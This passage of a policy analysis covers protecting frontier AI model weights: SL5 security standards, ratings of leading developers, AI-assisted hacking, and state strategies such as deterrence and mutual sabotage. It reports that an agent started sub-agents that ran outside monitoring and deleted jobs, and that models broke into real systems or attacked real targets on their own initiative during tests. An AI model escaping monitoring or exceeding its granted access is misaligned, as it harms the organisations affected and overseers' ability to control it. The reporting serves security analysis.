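Preventing theft does not prevent tampering. A cap on outgoing data, for example, does not stop harmful data from coming in. Thiergart argues that sabotage would remain a serious threat even if a rival had caught up and no longer needed to steal anything. If AI systems were doing most of the research, a side slowed by a hidden fault might lose its lead and never regain it.

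Digital signatures are the basic defence. After approving a program, the developer computes its fingerprint and signs it with a secret key. The chip recomputes the fingerprint before running the program and does not run it if anything has changed. The SL5 Standard requires chips in the enclaves to check all code this way, including firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip. RAND also recommends frequently comparing the software that protects the weights with a secure master copy. Engineers could extend these checks to the weights.

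A valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the file since the developer approved it. If someone corrupted the training data, the model may have learned harmful behaviour from it before the developer signed the file.

Thiergart and colleagues want all outside data held in a separate staging area, where automatic systems screen it and quarantine anything suspicious for people to review. Their draft applies this to code, images and test questions as well as training text, since an AI model might process any of them.

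The amount of data makes screening difficult. Suppose a developer collects 15 trillion tokens of training text in 15 billion documents of 1,000 tokens each. A screening system that wrongly flagged one harmless document in a thousand would quarantine 15 million. The draft allows reviewers to check a sample instead, but they might miss a small number of carefully disguised documents. Screening is the weakest part of the plan by Thiergart and colleagues, who acknowledge that even the best available methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers and that solving the problem will take research breakthroughs.

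Hardware can also arrive already compromised. The draft calls for developers to inspect critical components and to test a sample of AI chips before accepting them, checking among other things that the chips reject unsigned code. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US government map the supply chains of AI data centres and discourage the data centres from buying components from China. Sample testing is good at finding a fault that affects a whole batch but may miss a few altered chips. If someone tampered with 10 of 100,000 chips, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10% chance of including any of them.

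Thiergart and colleagues also aim to protect availability, but their plan for this is less developed. They recommend using several suppliers for important parts where possible. If one of their encryption devices failed, it would cut the connection, which would protect the data but could interrupt work. They also leave open how to provide backup devices.

### Preparation time and slower research

The SL5 Task Force wants developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to, but does not expect them to operate at that level all the time from now on. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, the think tank that hosts the group, gives a range of three to six months. To switch that quickly, a developer would need the buildings, hardware and screened staff in place before deciding.

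Chips may cause the longest delay. Manufacturers have to include security features before they finalise a design, and developing those features takes years. Many of the chips developers will install in 2028 are probably already being designed. Thiergart and colleagues say they do not know whether suitable chips will be available in time. A developer that starts late can still shield its buildings and separate its networks, but it cannot add missing circuits to chips it has already bought.

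Staffing is another constraint. Thiergart considers the US government's clearance process too slow for AI companies, many of whose technical staff are not American citizens. She also thinks that extreme compartmentalisation would reduce productivity too much, and that few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. The draft standard provides for secure offices in cities, which would reduce the last problem but add more sites to protect.

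The SL5 Standard does not estimate the total cost or the loss of research speed, though some work would clearly suffer more than other work. Researchers could no longer write and run code interactively inside an enclave, because all code there must first be tested and signed. RAND notes that many popular programs for debugging and for studying how models work internally (interpretability research) give users full access to the weights. Such programs would break RAND's rules even at SL3. At SL4, developers might have to rebuild common machine-learning software themselves, because it depends on too much outside code to pass a strict security review.

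These restrictions would affect people who study the model's weights more than people who only need its answers. Many safety researchers study the weights, so a developer that adopted the measures without building good tools for these researchers could make its model harder to understand as well as harder to steal.

### Training at more than one site

The restrictions are hardest to work under when a developer wants to train a model in several data centres at once. Each enclave must fit within a single facility, and Thiergart and colleagues forbid direct network connections between enclaves at different sites. Any transfer too large for the cap on outgoing data must go by encrypted drive.

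When sites exchange training updates on drives carried by courier, the main obstacle is delay. A courier who delivers 1 terabyte a day provides an average of about 12 megabytes a second, more than a thousand times a cap of 10 kilobytes a second. But during training, the chips normally combine their updates to the weights after every step, which may take only seconds. With a daily courier, each site would have to work alone for a day before combining its results with the others.

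Thiergart and colleagues speculate that reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and receiving scores, might still work with daily exchanges. They also ask whether several encryption devices in a row could make a long-distance connection secure enough against a state. If so, a later version of the standard might permit faster links between enclaves.

Until then, a developer could avoid the problem by training at one very large site. Sites as large as Colossus 2 already exist, so the rule does not yet prevent frontier training. It would become a much greater burden if the largest training runs needed more power than any single site could supply, because the developer would then have to choose between a smaller model and a less secure one.

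## How well protected are the leading developers, and is AI changing the balance?

OpenAI and Anthropic are far from having the defences that RAND and the SL5 Task Force describe. On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security reviews put both companies at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal gangs and disgruntled employees. Stopping ordinary operations by a foreign intelligence agency requires SL4.

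### How far to trust the ratings

Faisal reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (2026) that the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter. Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report. Anthropic disputed the newspaper's description of the assessments, saying that RAND had done them without access to Anthropic's internal systems.

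That objection is a reason not to put much weight on the difference between SL3 and just below it, since an outsider may overlook a working control, or a weakness that only an insider would know about. The finding that neither company has reached SL4 is fairly safe, though. SL4 requires separate machines or data centres with hardware limits on every connection, and a company could hardly build and staff all that without well-informed outsiders hearing of it.

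Brianna Rosen, who has examined security at both companies and used to work for the National Security Council, told the newspaper that they "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Rosen thinks they would have to isolate systems from outside networks, tighten control of suppliers and restrict employees' access, all of which could slow their research. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the NSA, thinks the companies spend too little on security given the dangers they describe. She thinks they could do much more and that the law should require them to.

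The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* also places frontier developers at roughly SL3. This agreement is only mild confirmation, because people who follow the subject read the same few documents and talk to each other.

### What Anthropic places outside its safeguards

Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, covering February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of it, summarises the appendix on model weights. Anthropic designed its protections against cybercriminals, hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause) and corporate spies. They are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or to stop state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, including itself, can stop such attackers.

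The exclusion of insiders matters to the disputed rating because RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 is supposed to stop. A company that excludes sophisticated insiders from the threats it claims to protect against may therefore fall short of SL3 by its own account. How far short depends on what "sophisticated" covers, since a disgruntled researcher with ordinary access might not be included.

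Anthropic had already excluded states in May 2025, when it described its weight protections as measures against non-state attackers. These included limits on outgoing data, control over which software runs on employees' computers, and a rule that two people must authorise sensitive access. The August 2026 report lists ten such controls, several of which match RAND's SL3 measures. Anthropic blacked out caveats to six of the ten without showing which six. Publishing a list of weak points would be foolish, but outsiders cannot judge how well the controls work without the redacted caveats.

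Anthropic expects protecting its models to become harder for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from suppliers whose own security varies. AI abilities are improving faster than defences. Stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive as developers check customers' identities more strictly and make distillation harder, so a state that can no longer copy a model's abilities through fake accounts might try to steal the weights instead.

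Some incidents from 2026 suggest that detection is a weak point. Anthropic learned only through an outside tip in April that contractors at data-labelling companies had gained access to models beyond their assigned work, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The route had been open for several weeks and gave access to Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic closed it the day it received the tip, and nobody took any weights or customer data.

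In another case from the risk report, an Anthropic employee set an AI agent to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic discovered these agents only because of the damage. It believes the deletion was a mistake, but has no monitoring record to confirm that. Someone quietly copying files would not have caused damage that alerted the company.

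In September, CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI with the help of Claude. Their three-person team was much smaller than the group of ten experienced professionals that SL3 security should be able to stop. However, the break-in is weak evidence of how well OpenAI protects its model weights, because a company can guard its weights much better than its outer network.

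Both companies are trying to improve their security. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has hired from the CIA. It quotes the head of Strider, an intelligence company, as saying that states now target big technology companies "in the same way" as countries. Unlike most software engineers, former intelligence officers know how states recruit insiders. But hiring them is much quicker than rebuilding a data centre, so it is weak evidence of how soon either company will reach SL4.

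### What other developers have promised

No comparable rating is public for Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI or any Chinese developer, but some of them state their aims in their safety policies. The comparison below draws on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* of February 2025 and xAI's *Risk Management Framework* of August 2025. It also uses the commitments companies signed at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul.

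| Developer | Published aim for protecting weights | Public rating on RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Stop criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies | At or just below SL3, disputed |
| OpenAI | Strong security controls for models with "High" dangerous capabilities; no RAND level named | At or just below SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | SL2 for models that could help with weapons or hacking; SL3 or SL4 for models that could speed up or automate AI research | None |
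| Meta | Restricted access and protection against theft for its most dangerous models, as far as practicable | None |
| xAI | Stop a motivated attacker who is not backed by a state | None |
| Z.ai | A general promise, made in Seoul, to invest in protecting unreleased weights | None |
| DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba | No specific target appears to be public | None |

Google DeepMind's policy is the most informative of these because an outsider could in principle check a model's abilities against a named level of protection. But the policy only recommends levels and doesn't show that the company has reached them. OpenAI went further in one respect by promising to halt development of a model with "Critical" capabilities until it had worked out what safeguards such a model needs, although OpenAI itself judges whether a model has those capabilities.

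Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 24 February, separates recommendations for the whole industry from the company's own roadmap and provides for regular risk reports and outside reviews. The reports and reviews are why more is known about Anthropic's weaknesses than about any other company's, but that is not evidence that the companies that publish least are safer.

The Chinese developers' silence is partly excusable, since some of them give their finished weights away. But a state might want to tamper with a model before its release, and everyone who downloaded the model would then get the flaw.

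### A forecast from April 2025

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, follows an imaginary leading American company called OpenBrain and has a supplement called the *Security Forecast*. OpenBrain is at SL2 in early 2026 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. In February 2027, China steals the weights of its best model.

AI 2027 forecast the level of security well, though it was slightly optimistic. OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 in December 2026, about six months after OpenBrain reached it in the scenario. Chinese spies in the scenario also regularly steal research secrets well before they try to steal the weights. The public record contains a few such cases, and the distillation campaigns have perhaps helped Chinese developers more than spying has.

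In the scenario, China's government pulls the country's leading researchers into a single national effort in mid-2026, but the six companies in the American advisory of September 2026 still release competing models. A unified project could more easily gather enough chips to exploit a stolen model, so the split among companies makes the theft forecast in the scenario somewhat less rewarding.

The scenario was also more optimistic about detection. One of OpenBrain's own AI systems notices the unusual transfer, and the company tells the White House. Anthropic discovered the year's two lapses through an outside tip and a batch of deleted jobs. With that level of monitoring, a real theft could go unnoticed for months. The central forecast remains open because its predicted date has not arrived, and a secret theft could leave it unresolved well after February.

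### AI systems as attackers

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems while under test, without a human attacker directing them there. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that OpenAI later acknowledged it could have reacted sooner to prevent the break-in. The incident showed that the models could defeat a real company's defences and that their developer was slow to stop them.

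It was not unique. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computers after a mistake in an outside evaluator's set-up let them reach the internet. In separate tests in late July, UK AISI deliberately gave several models internet access and ran one challenge 122 times. In ten of those runs, or about 8%, a model took action against real targets on its own initiative. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

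The testers had switched off the safeguards against hacking in all these cases, so the figures better reflect what a thief with the weights could do than what an ordinary customer could. The incidents also complicate defence, because most of RAND's measures are designed for human insiders. A developer now has thousands of AI agents working inside its network, some with access to sensitive systems, and vetting interviews and travel rules are useless against them.

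Human attackers have adopted AI agents quickly. In November 2025, Anthropic documented a suspected state-backed campaign in which AI carried out attacks largely on its own. By September 2026, it had found the same method in every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic sees only the attackers who use its models or whom it chooses to investigate, so its findings show that the method has spread but not how common it is.

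This affects RAND's scale, which defines classes of attacker partly by labour. An OC3 operation uses ten people for several months, which is 40 person-months if we assume four months. An OC4 operation uses a hundred people for a year, or 1,200 person-months. AI would have to multiply each person's output thirtyfold for the smaller team to match the larger one in labour alone. That is a large increase, but perhaps achievable for searching code, which many AI agents can do at once. The smaller team would still lack a state's other advantages, such as recruited insiders, operatives who can enter buildings, and protection from arrest.

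AI may make more difference to states' own capabilities. If it halves the labour needed for each OC4 operation, the same staff can mount twice as many operations as RAND estimated in 2024, or put twice the effort into the targets they want most. A developer whose defences have not changed since 2024 may in effect now rank lower on RAND's scale.

On the day the *Financial Times* published the ratings, the *New York Times* reported that hackers tied to China were suspected of using AI to break into several US government agencies. Their targets included sensitive networks used by the CIA and the FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). American officials said the hackers had used a tool called Artex, which automates attacks and lets users target many organisations at once. Those agencies have defended themselves against foreign states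 for decades, so if the officials are right, an AI company at SL3 should not expect to do better.

### Whether ordinary precautions are enough

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or with illicitly resold access to closed ones. The agency found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not new in kind, and said good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

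This is good advice for a hospital, a small business or a developer, since several of the lapses above involved ordinary failures such as a wrongly configured test or an unmonitored account. It is much weaker evidence about a state that has singled out one company. The agency was describing attacks it had seen, most of which came from people looking for easy victims, whereas an attacker who wants a particular model will not move on to another company when the first attempt fails.

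Other experts question how much difference the newest models have made. In April, Fortune (2026) reported that some researchers thought smaller, openly available models might already be able to do much of what Mythos could. AISLE, an AI security company, had looked at several of the flaws that Anthropic highlighted when it announced Mythos. The tests of Kimi K3 three months later point the other way, at least for complete attacks, in which it fell well short of the best American models. Both findings may be right, because recognising a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack.

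The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, argues that the recent gains follow a long-term trend. Early in 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Mythos then reached 93%. That score looks only slightly above the trend, but the gain is larger when measured by failures, since the share of unsolved tasks fell from about 20% to 7%. A steady trend is also reassuring only if defenders have used the advance warning to prepare.

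### Finding the flaws first

A model that can attack software can also help the software's owner repair it. Defenders have some natural advantages because they can read all their own code, test a program before releasing it and run as many agents as they can afford. Anthropic restricted Mythos 5 to invited organisations through Project Glasswing, a joint effort to secure important software, and released Fable 5, which has the same weights but broader safeguards, to the public. OpenAI prefers a broader approach, and in its cybersecurity action plan it rejects both unrestricted release and limiting the strongest tools to a few selected organisations.

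A head start helps more when both sides find the same flaws. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws and a state's AI system can find 20 of them. If the developer's system finds and fixes 80% of the flaws, independently of what the state finds, the state is left with about four, which is still enough for an attack. If both use similar models, they will tend to find the same flaws, so the developer's repairs might remove nearly all of the state's 20. The side with the better model gains most, because it can find flaws the other side cannot.

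A frontier developer should benefit from AI more than most organisations because it has the strongest model before anyone else and can use it to look for flaws in its own systems first. Theft would destroy that advantage for everyone who depends on it, since the thief could use the same model to search for flaws at the same time.

Repairs also take time, because a supplier has to write and test a fix and then every customer has to install it. An attacker needs only one organisation that hasn't installed it. In late August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other signatories of an open letter predicted more numerous and more complicated AI attacks in the months ahead, but wrote of a "defenders' window" in which organisations could fix weaknesses that had built up over years. The phrase implies that this opportunity is temporary, presumably because cheaper models will become as capable. The companies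 also sell the tools they recommend, although that does not make the advice wrong.

ekr (2026), a working draft on AI security policy from July, judges that the present situation favours attackers and may do so for some time, despite some progress in using AI to secure software. That seems right for most organisations. For the frontier developers it is closer to even where software flaws are concerned, because they have the best tools and the staff to use them. AI does much less to stop a recruited employee or a compromised supplier. A state that finds the software route closing can turn to these, and Anthropic's exclusion of sophisticated insiders suggests that this route is the more open of the two.

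### Weaknesses in deployed cryptography

AI has also begun to affect the cryptography that other defences rely on. On 5 December 2026, in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the companies announced that each, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first, named no algorithms and are withholding their methods. They consider the weaknesses no immediate threat to the public, and say the findings do not affect the newer US standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers.

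Accounts differ on how serious the discovery is. Mehta describes software that can break certain encryption standards, which goes further than the companies' wording. Faisal reports that the NSA warned of a "significant threat" to cryptographic systems three days before the joint statement. According to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026), Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed that the discovery is new and valid and concerns algorithms now in use, but saw no immediate danger.

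Model security depends on both encryption and digital signatures. A weakness in signatures would threaten integrity more, because an attacker who could forge one might make altered software look approved. The companies have not named the algorithms, so outsiders cannot tell which of these protections, if either, the discovery affects.

Both companies now plan to finish moving to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027. Software is fairly easy to update, but hardware may be harder because the signing key that proves a chip's identity is built in at the factory. A developer may have to replace some chips or protect them in other ways.

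ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) points to a further danger: states can collect encrypted data now and decrypt it when they acquire the means. This worries governments more than it should worry a developer about its weights. A model file that a spy intercepts today and decrypts in three years will be badly out of date. Research plans and the personal details of staff last longer, and a recruiter could use both.

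The withheld methods have themselves become a target. They may be compact enough for one person to remember, and the two companies that hold them cannot reliably keep out a foreign intelligence agency. The methods may not stay secret for long even if nobody steals them. Two developers found weaknesses independently at about the same time, so a third with a similar model could probably do so too, and it might not tell the US government first.

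## What can a state do if it cannot keep rivals out?

If a country's AI companies cannot reliably keep out a foreign intelligence agency, its government can still threaten to punish theft, threaten to sabotage a rival's project, try to get ahead of everyone with a closed national project, or seek an agreement. Better security helps with all of these except the threat of sabotage, which works only if both sides stay vulnerable.

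### Punishing theft

A government can try to deter theft by threatening punishment that outweighs the gains. It might announce that a state caught stealing model weights or attacking a data centre will face economic sanctions and diplomatic consequences.

Gekker and colleagues report that experts at a workshop ranked a national strategy of this kind as the most important project for AI security. Only fourteen experts scored the projects: seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. The researchers recruited them through individual outreach and professional networks, and acknowledge that this may have biased the sample.

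The deterrence strategy's first place also depends on an unusual scale. The experts marked each project from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted these marks to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging, so a single 5 counts as much as ten 4s. The deterrence strategy averaged 46.89, barely ahead of sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies, at 46.75. Experts could skip projects, and if they gave only whole marks, the published average is possible only if nine people scored the deterrence strategy and gave it four 5s, two 4s, two 3s and a 2, an average of 4.0 on the original scale. The same method shows that twelve people scored intelligence sharing, with an average of 4.3. The ranking is good evidence that a few experts consider deterrence extremely important, but weak evidence that the group preferred it to every other project.

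Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, largely classified policy for officials and a short public statement that leaves the exact responses vague. They say no American office is yet responsible for extending existing deterrence policy to AI. They do not expect this approach to stop every attack, and would count fewer and less severe attacks as a success.

Attribution is a serious difficulty. According to Gekker and colleagues, the American government can usually work out who carried out a major cyber operation but finds it harder to publish convincing proof, so the accused state can deny everything. Officials would have to decide in advance whether to act on evidence they cannot show. A theft that nobody notices goes unpunished. If a state expects only a one-in-five chance that the victim will detect the theft and identify the thief, the penalty has to be at least five times the gain to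 deter it, or at least $15 billion for a model worth $3 billion to the thief.

Private ownership adds to the uncertainty, because frontier models belong to companies and the American government has not clearly committed to respond if a foreign state attacks them. A strategy would have to settle what the government and the companies owe each other. Companies would presumably have to report thefts promptly, since the government cannot punish a theft that a company keeps quiet about, as OpenAI did with its 2023 break-in.

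A government that publicly threatens a fixed response may have to choose between escalating a minor incident and losing credibility. Gekker and colleagues also warn that when a government names certain AI assets as strategic, it reveals to rivals that those assets are valuable and vulnerable.

The United States already punishes some thefts. In October 2026 it sanctioned companies and investors, but not a government, over the Google trade secrets that Linwei Ding stole. Ding had finished copying the files more than three years earlier. Penalties like these might discourage a start-up from hiring a thief, but they would probably not deter a state that considers a frontier model one of its top intelligence targets.

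### Threatening to disable a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang describe a more forceful kind of deterrence. They call it mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. It concerns superintelligence, which Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, defines as a system that exceeds human abilities in every strategically important domain. The argument, as Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate it, has five steps:

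1. A state with sole control of superintelligence could develop new weapons so quickly that it would dominate every rival, and might even make their nuclear deterrents useless.
2. Rivals could not trust a promise that it would use this power peacefully.
3. Their governments understand the danger, or soon will.
4. They are able to disrupt such a project, because it needs enormous, visible data centres and fragile supply chains, and because most AI companies have poor security.
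5. They will therefore threaten to disable any project that seems close to superintelligence, and states that expect this will hold back.

Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest treating an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves, as the trigger for a response. The response would begin with covert interference and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks and, in the worst case, wider hostilities.

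The name mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off of the Cold War. Under MAIM, however, a state sabotages a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than retaliating after an attack. The threat therefore does not depend on identifying the saboteur, because a government that expects someone to wreck its project has a reason not to start it.

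Critics dispute the argument from its first step onwards. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that one country could gain such an overwhelming advantage, because the United States and China seem to be only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a country that fully automated its research could quickly leap ahead. The disagreement depends on whether faster AI research will lead to further acceleration, which is unsettled, and MAIM matters much less if it does not.

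### Whether the threat would work

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by the research institute MIRI, tests the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. MIRI shares the proposal's aim, since it wants governments to prevent the development of superintelligence altogether, but it doubts the method. Hendrycks and Khoja wrote their later essay mainly to answer other critics, but many of their replies also apply to MIRI's paper.

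| Condition | MIRI's doubt | Reply by Hendrycks and Khoja to this or a similar doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can reach superintelligence without crossing the red line | Automated research may lead there too quickly for anyone to react | Most projections allow months or years |
| Rivals can monitor the red line | Even developers cannot predict what their next model will be able to do | Agencies already spy on rivals' AI work, and inspections could add to what they learn |
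| Rivals can state it clearly | Automation advances gradually, so no single step seems to justify an attack | Vague threats can deter too |
| The threatening state is able to act | Sabotage would delay a project rather than end it | Protecting a project against sabotage would itself slow the rival down |
| It is willing to act | Open attacks could have grave diplomatic and military consequences | Norms will change once governments grasp the danger |
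| The penalty outweighs the prize | A delay is a small price for a chance at world dominance | Threats can at least steer a rival towards safer methods |
| The threatened state weighs costs and benefits | Fear or ambition may lead its leaders to gamble | Security officials on both sides understand the stakes |

The red line is the weakest part of the plan. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that nuclear deterrence succeeds partly because a nuclear attack is a clear red line. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the United States has never said exactly which cyberattacks would provoke a nuclear response, yet nobody has taken down its power grid with a cyberattack. But everyone would notice if the grid failed, whereas METR could estimate only roughly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, even with the company's internal data. A foreign intelligence agency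 would have to make a similar judgement from outside, and that judgement might start a war.

Inspections would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand them. MIRI considers this circular, because a state needs to know what is happening inside a project before it can credibly threaten to attack at the right moment. Spying could supply some of that knowledge at first. However, Jason Ross Arnold points out in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that spies who can monitor a project closely can often also steal from it. The victim could not easily tell whether they had come to monitor or to steal.

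Arnold also thinks states would watch the wrong things. Chips and data centres are easy to count, but new algorithms and better use of data also drive progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. A state could miss a breakthrough or mistake a harmless project for a dangerous one. Suppose a rival has 20 large projects, one of them dangerous, and an agency has a 90% chance of recognising the dangerous one and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging each harmless one. On average, it will raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false.

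Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, whom Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raise another objection. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so the threat of sabotage adds little reason to comply. Even a 90% chance of successful sabotage may not deter a state, because the remaining 10% chance gives racing a positive expected value if success is worth more than ten times the project's cost. A government that expects success to bring world domination will think it is. To deter such a government, rivals would have to threaten something besides the project, and MIRI regards that kind of threat as much more likely to escalate.

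Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics are blaming MAIM for dangers that any race to superintelligence would create. States might attack each other's projects anyway, and agreed steps and regular talks would then reduce the risk of misunderstanding. That is a good argument for the talks but a weaker one for making sabotage respectable, because governments that come to see sabotage as normal self-defence may also use it against projects that threaten only their commercial position.

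### How MAIM conflicts with strong security

MAIM requires each side's projects to remain vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of a missile attack would be left, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly advise states to avoid protecting their AI projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. A company that moved to SL5 might therefore alarm a foreign government because its defences worked.

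A state could reduce this conflict by choosing measures that protect against theft but not sabotage. A cap on outgoing data, for example, makes a model hard to copy but leaves the data centre just as easy to disable. Isolated networks, screened staff and trusted hardware, however, obstruct both thieves and saboteurs. A state could therefore adopt some of the measures in the SL5 Standard without undermining MAIM, but probably not all of them.

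Poor protection against theft also undermines MAIM. Once someone has copied the weights, a rival cannot eliminate the model by destroying the original data centre, and may not know where the copy is. A government that wants rivals to be able to stop its project, and to believe they can, therefore has a reason to guard the weights very closely.

### Racing ahead in a closed national project

A government might instead take over AI development and try to gain a decisive lead before anyone can interfere. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across cognitive tasks.

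*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what such a project would need, without taking a position on whether it is a good idea. The US government might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept its contracts and to direct computing power to the project. That could amount to a ban on frontier training anywhere else, although experts dispute whether the law would allow it.

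The project would have a board with legal authority to block the training of new models, and both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A separate division would follow rivals' progress and prepare for stolen weights or military threats. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an emergency channel like CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. A government would need that speed if it discovered a theft in progress.

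Government control would bring security clearances and threat intelligence that companies lack. It would also concentrate the most valuable models, chips and researchers in one organisation, perhaps in one place. Strict security might drive away some of the best researchers.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that such a race is self-defeating. They accept two of its supporters' assumptions: superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and governments understand this and put their own survival first. A national project then gains no lasting advantage if rivals keep pace through espionage. But if espionage fails, rivals face permanent subjection and may use force while they still can, since a limited attack might look less dangerous to them than waiting.

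Katzke and Futerman consider three ways around this problem and reject each. The rivals might not grasp the implications of superintelligence, but then there would be no race to win. The project might conceal its progress, but its construction and power use would reveal it. Or the rivals might believe they could still win, but then the race would be too close for anyone to risk slowing down for safety. They add that a rushed project is more likely to lose control of its system, and that even a well-controlled system would give a few people enormous power at home.

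### What the dilemma leaves out

Espionage seldom succeeds or fails completely. In the earlier illustration of a rival with a tenth of the leader's computing power, leaked methods cut its wait from 15 months to 10. The rival still trails the leader, but not hopelessly. A state that obtains one model and then loses access is in a similar position, because its copy is useful but becomes more outdated every month.

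A rival that cannot rely on espionage also has options other than force. It could build more data centres, train on open-weight models, bargain, or interfere in ways that slow the leader without starting a war. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which countries that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. In the tabletop exercises that MIRI describes, however, the American and Chinese teams repeatedly sabotaged each other's projects, which slowed both without stopping either. These were small samples of people playing a game, but the sabotage in MIRI's exercises is the sort of middle case that the dilemma between espionage and force omits.

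The Soviet Union stayed years behind the United States in developing the atomic bomb despite its successful spying, and neither country attacked the other's project. The comparison with AI is imperfect because the first atomic bombs did not threaten to make a rival permanently helpless, as superintelligence supposedly would.

Partial knowledge might even calm a rival. An intelligence agency that could see a project's progress, but could not copy the model, would have less reason to assume the worst. This would help only while the project was some distance from a decisive advantage. If the agency learned that success was weeks away, an attack would become more likely.

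The dilemma is therefore convincing when a project is close to an overwhelming and permanent advantage and everyone knows it. It describes late 2026 poorly, since the leaders are months ahead and the benefits of a lead are uncertain. A government that started a national project now would probably face years of partial leaks and minor sabotage first, and it would face the full dilemma only if it were about to win.

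A simpler case against racing comes from *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), which argues that governments get very little from removing safety rules to gain speed, because the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two per cent in thirteen months. Averages can hide larger gaps in the abilities that matter most to a state, as later hacking tests of Kimi K3 showed. But Abiri is right that a lead must last long enough to be used, and it will not if the winner's model is easy to steal.

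### Agreements as a problem of trust

Two rivals could agree that neither will build superintelligence. Many people expect such agreements to fail because each side would do better by cheating, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman think a race to superintelligence is so dangerous that each side would prefer to hold back as long as the other does, which would make it a trust dilemma instead.

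In one illustration, each state gets 10 points if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back then gives it an expected 10*p* points, and racing gives it 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The state should therefore hold back whenever *p* is greater than one-ninth, or about 11%, so even very imperfect verification would be enough.

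The result depends heavily on how much a state expects to gain by racing alone. If racing alone were worth 9 points instead of 2, each state would need to be more than 50% confident that the other would not race. Above 10 points, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma and trust no longer helps. A government that is sure it can control superintelligence will put a high value on racing alone, so disagreement about the technical risk is also disagreement about whether a treaty can work.

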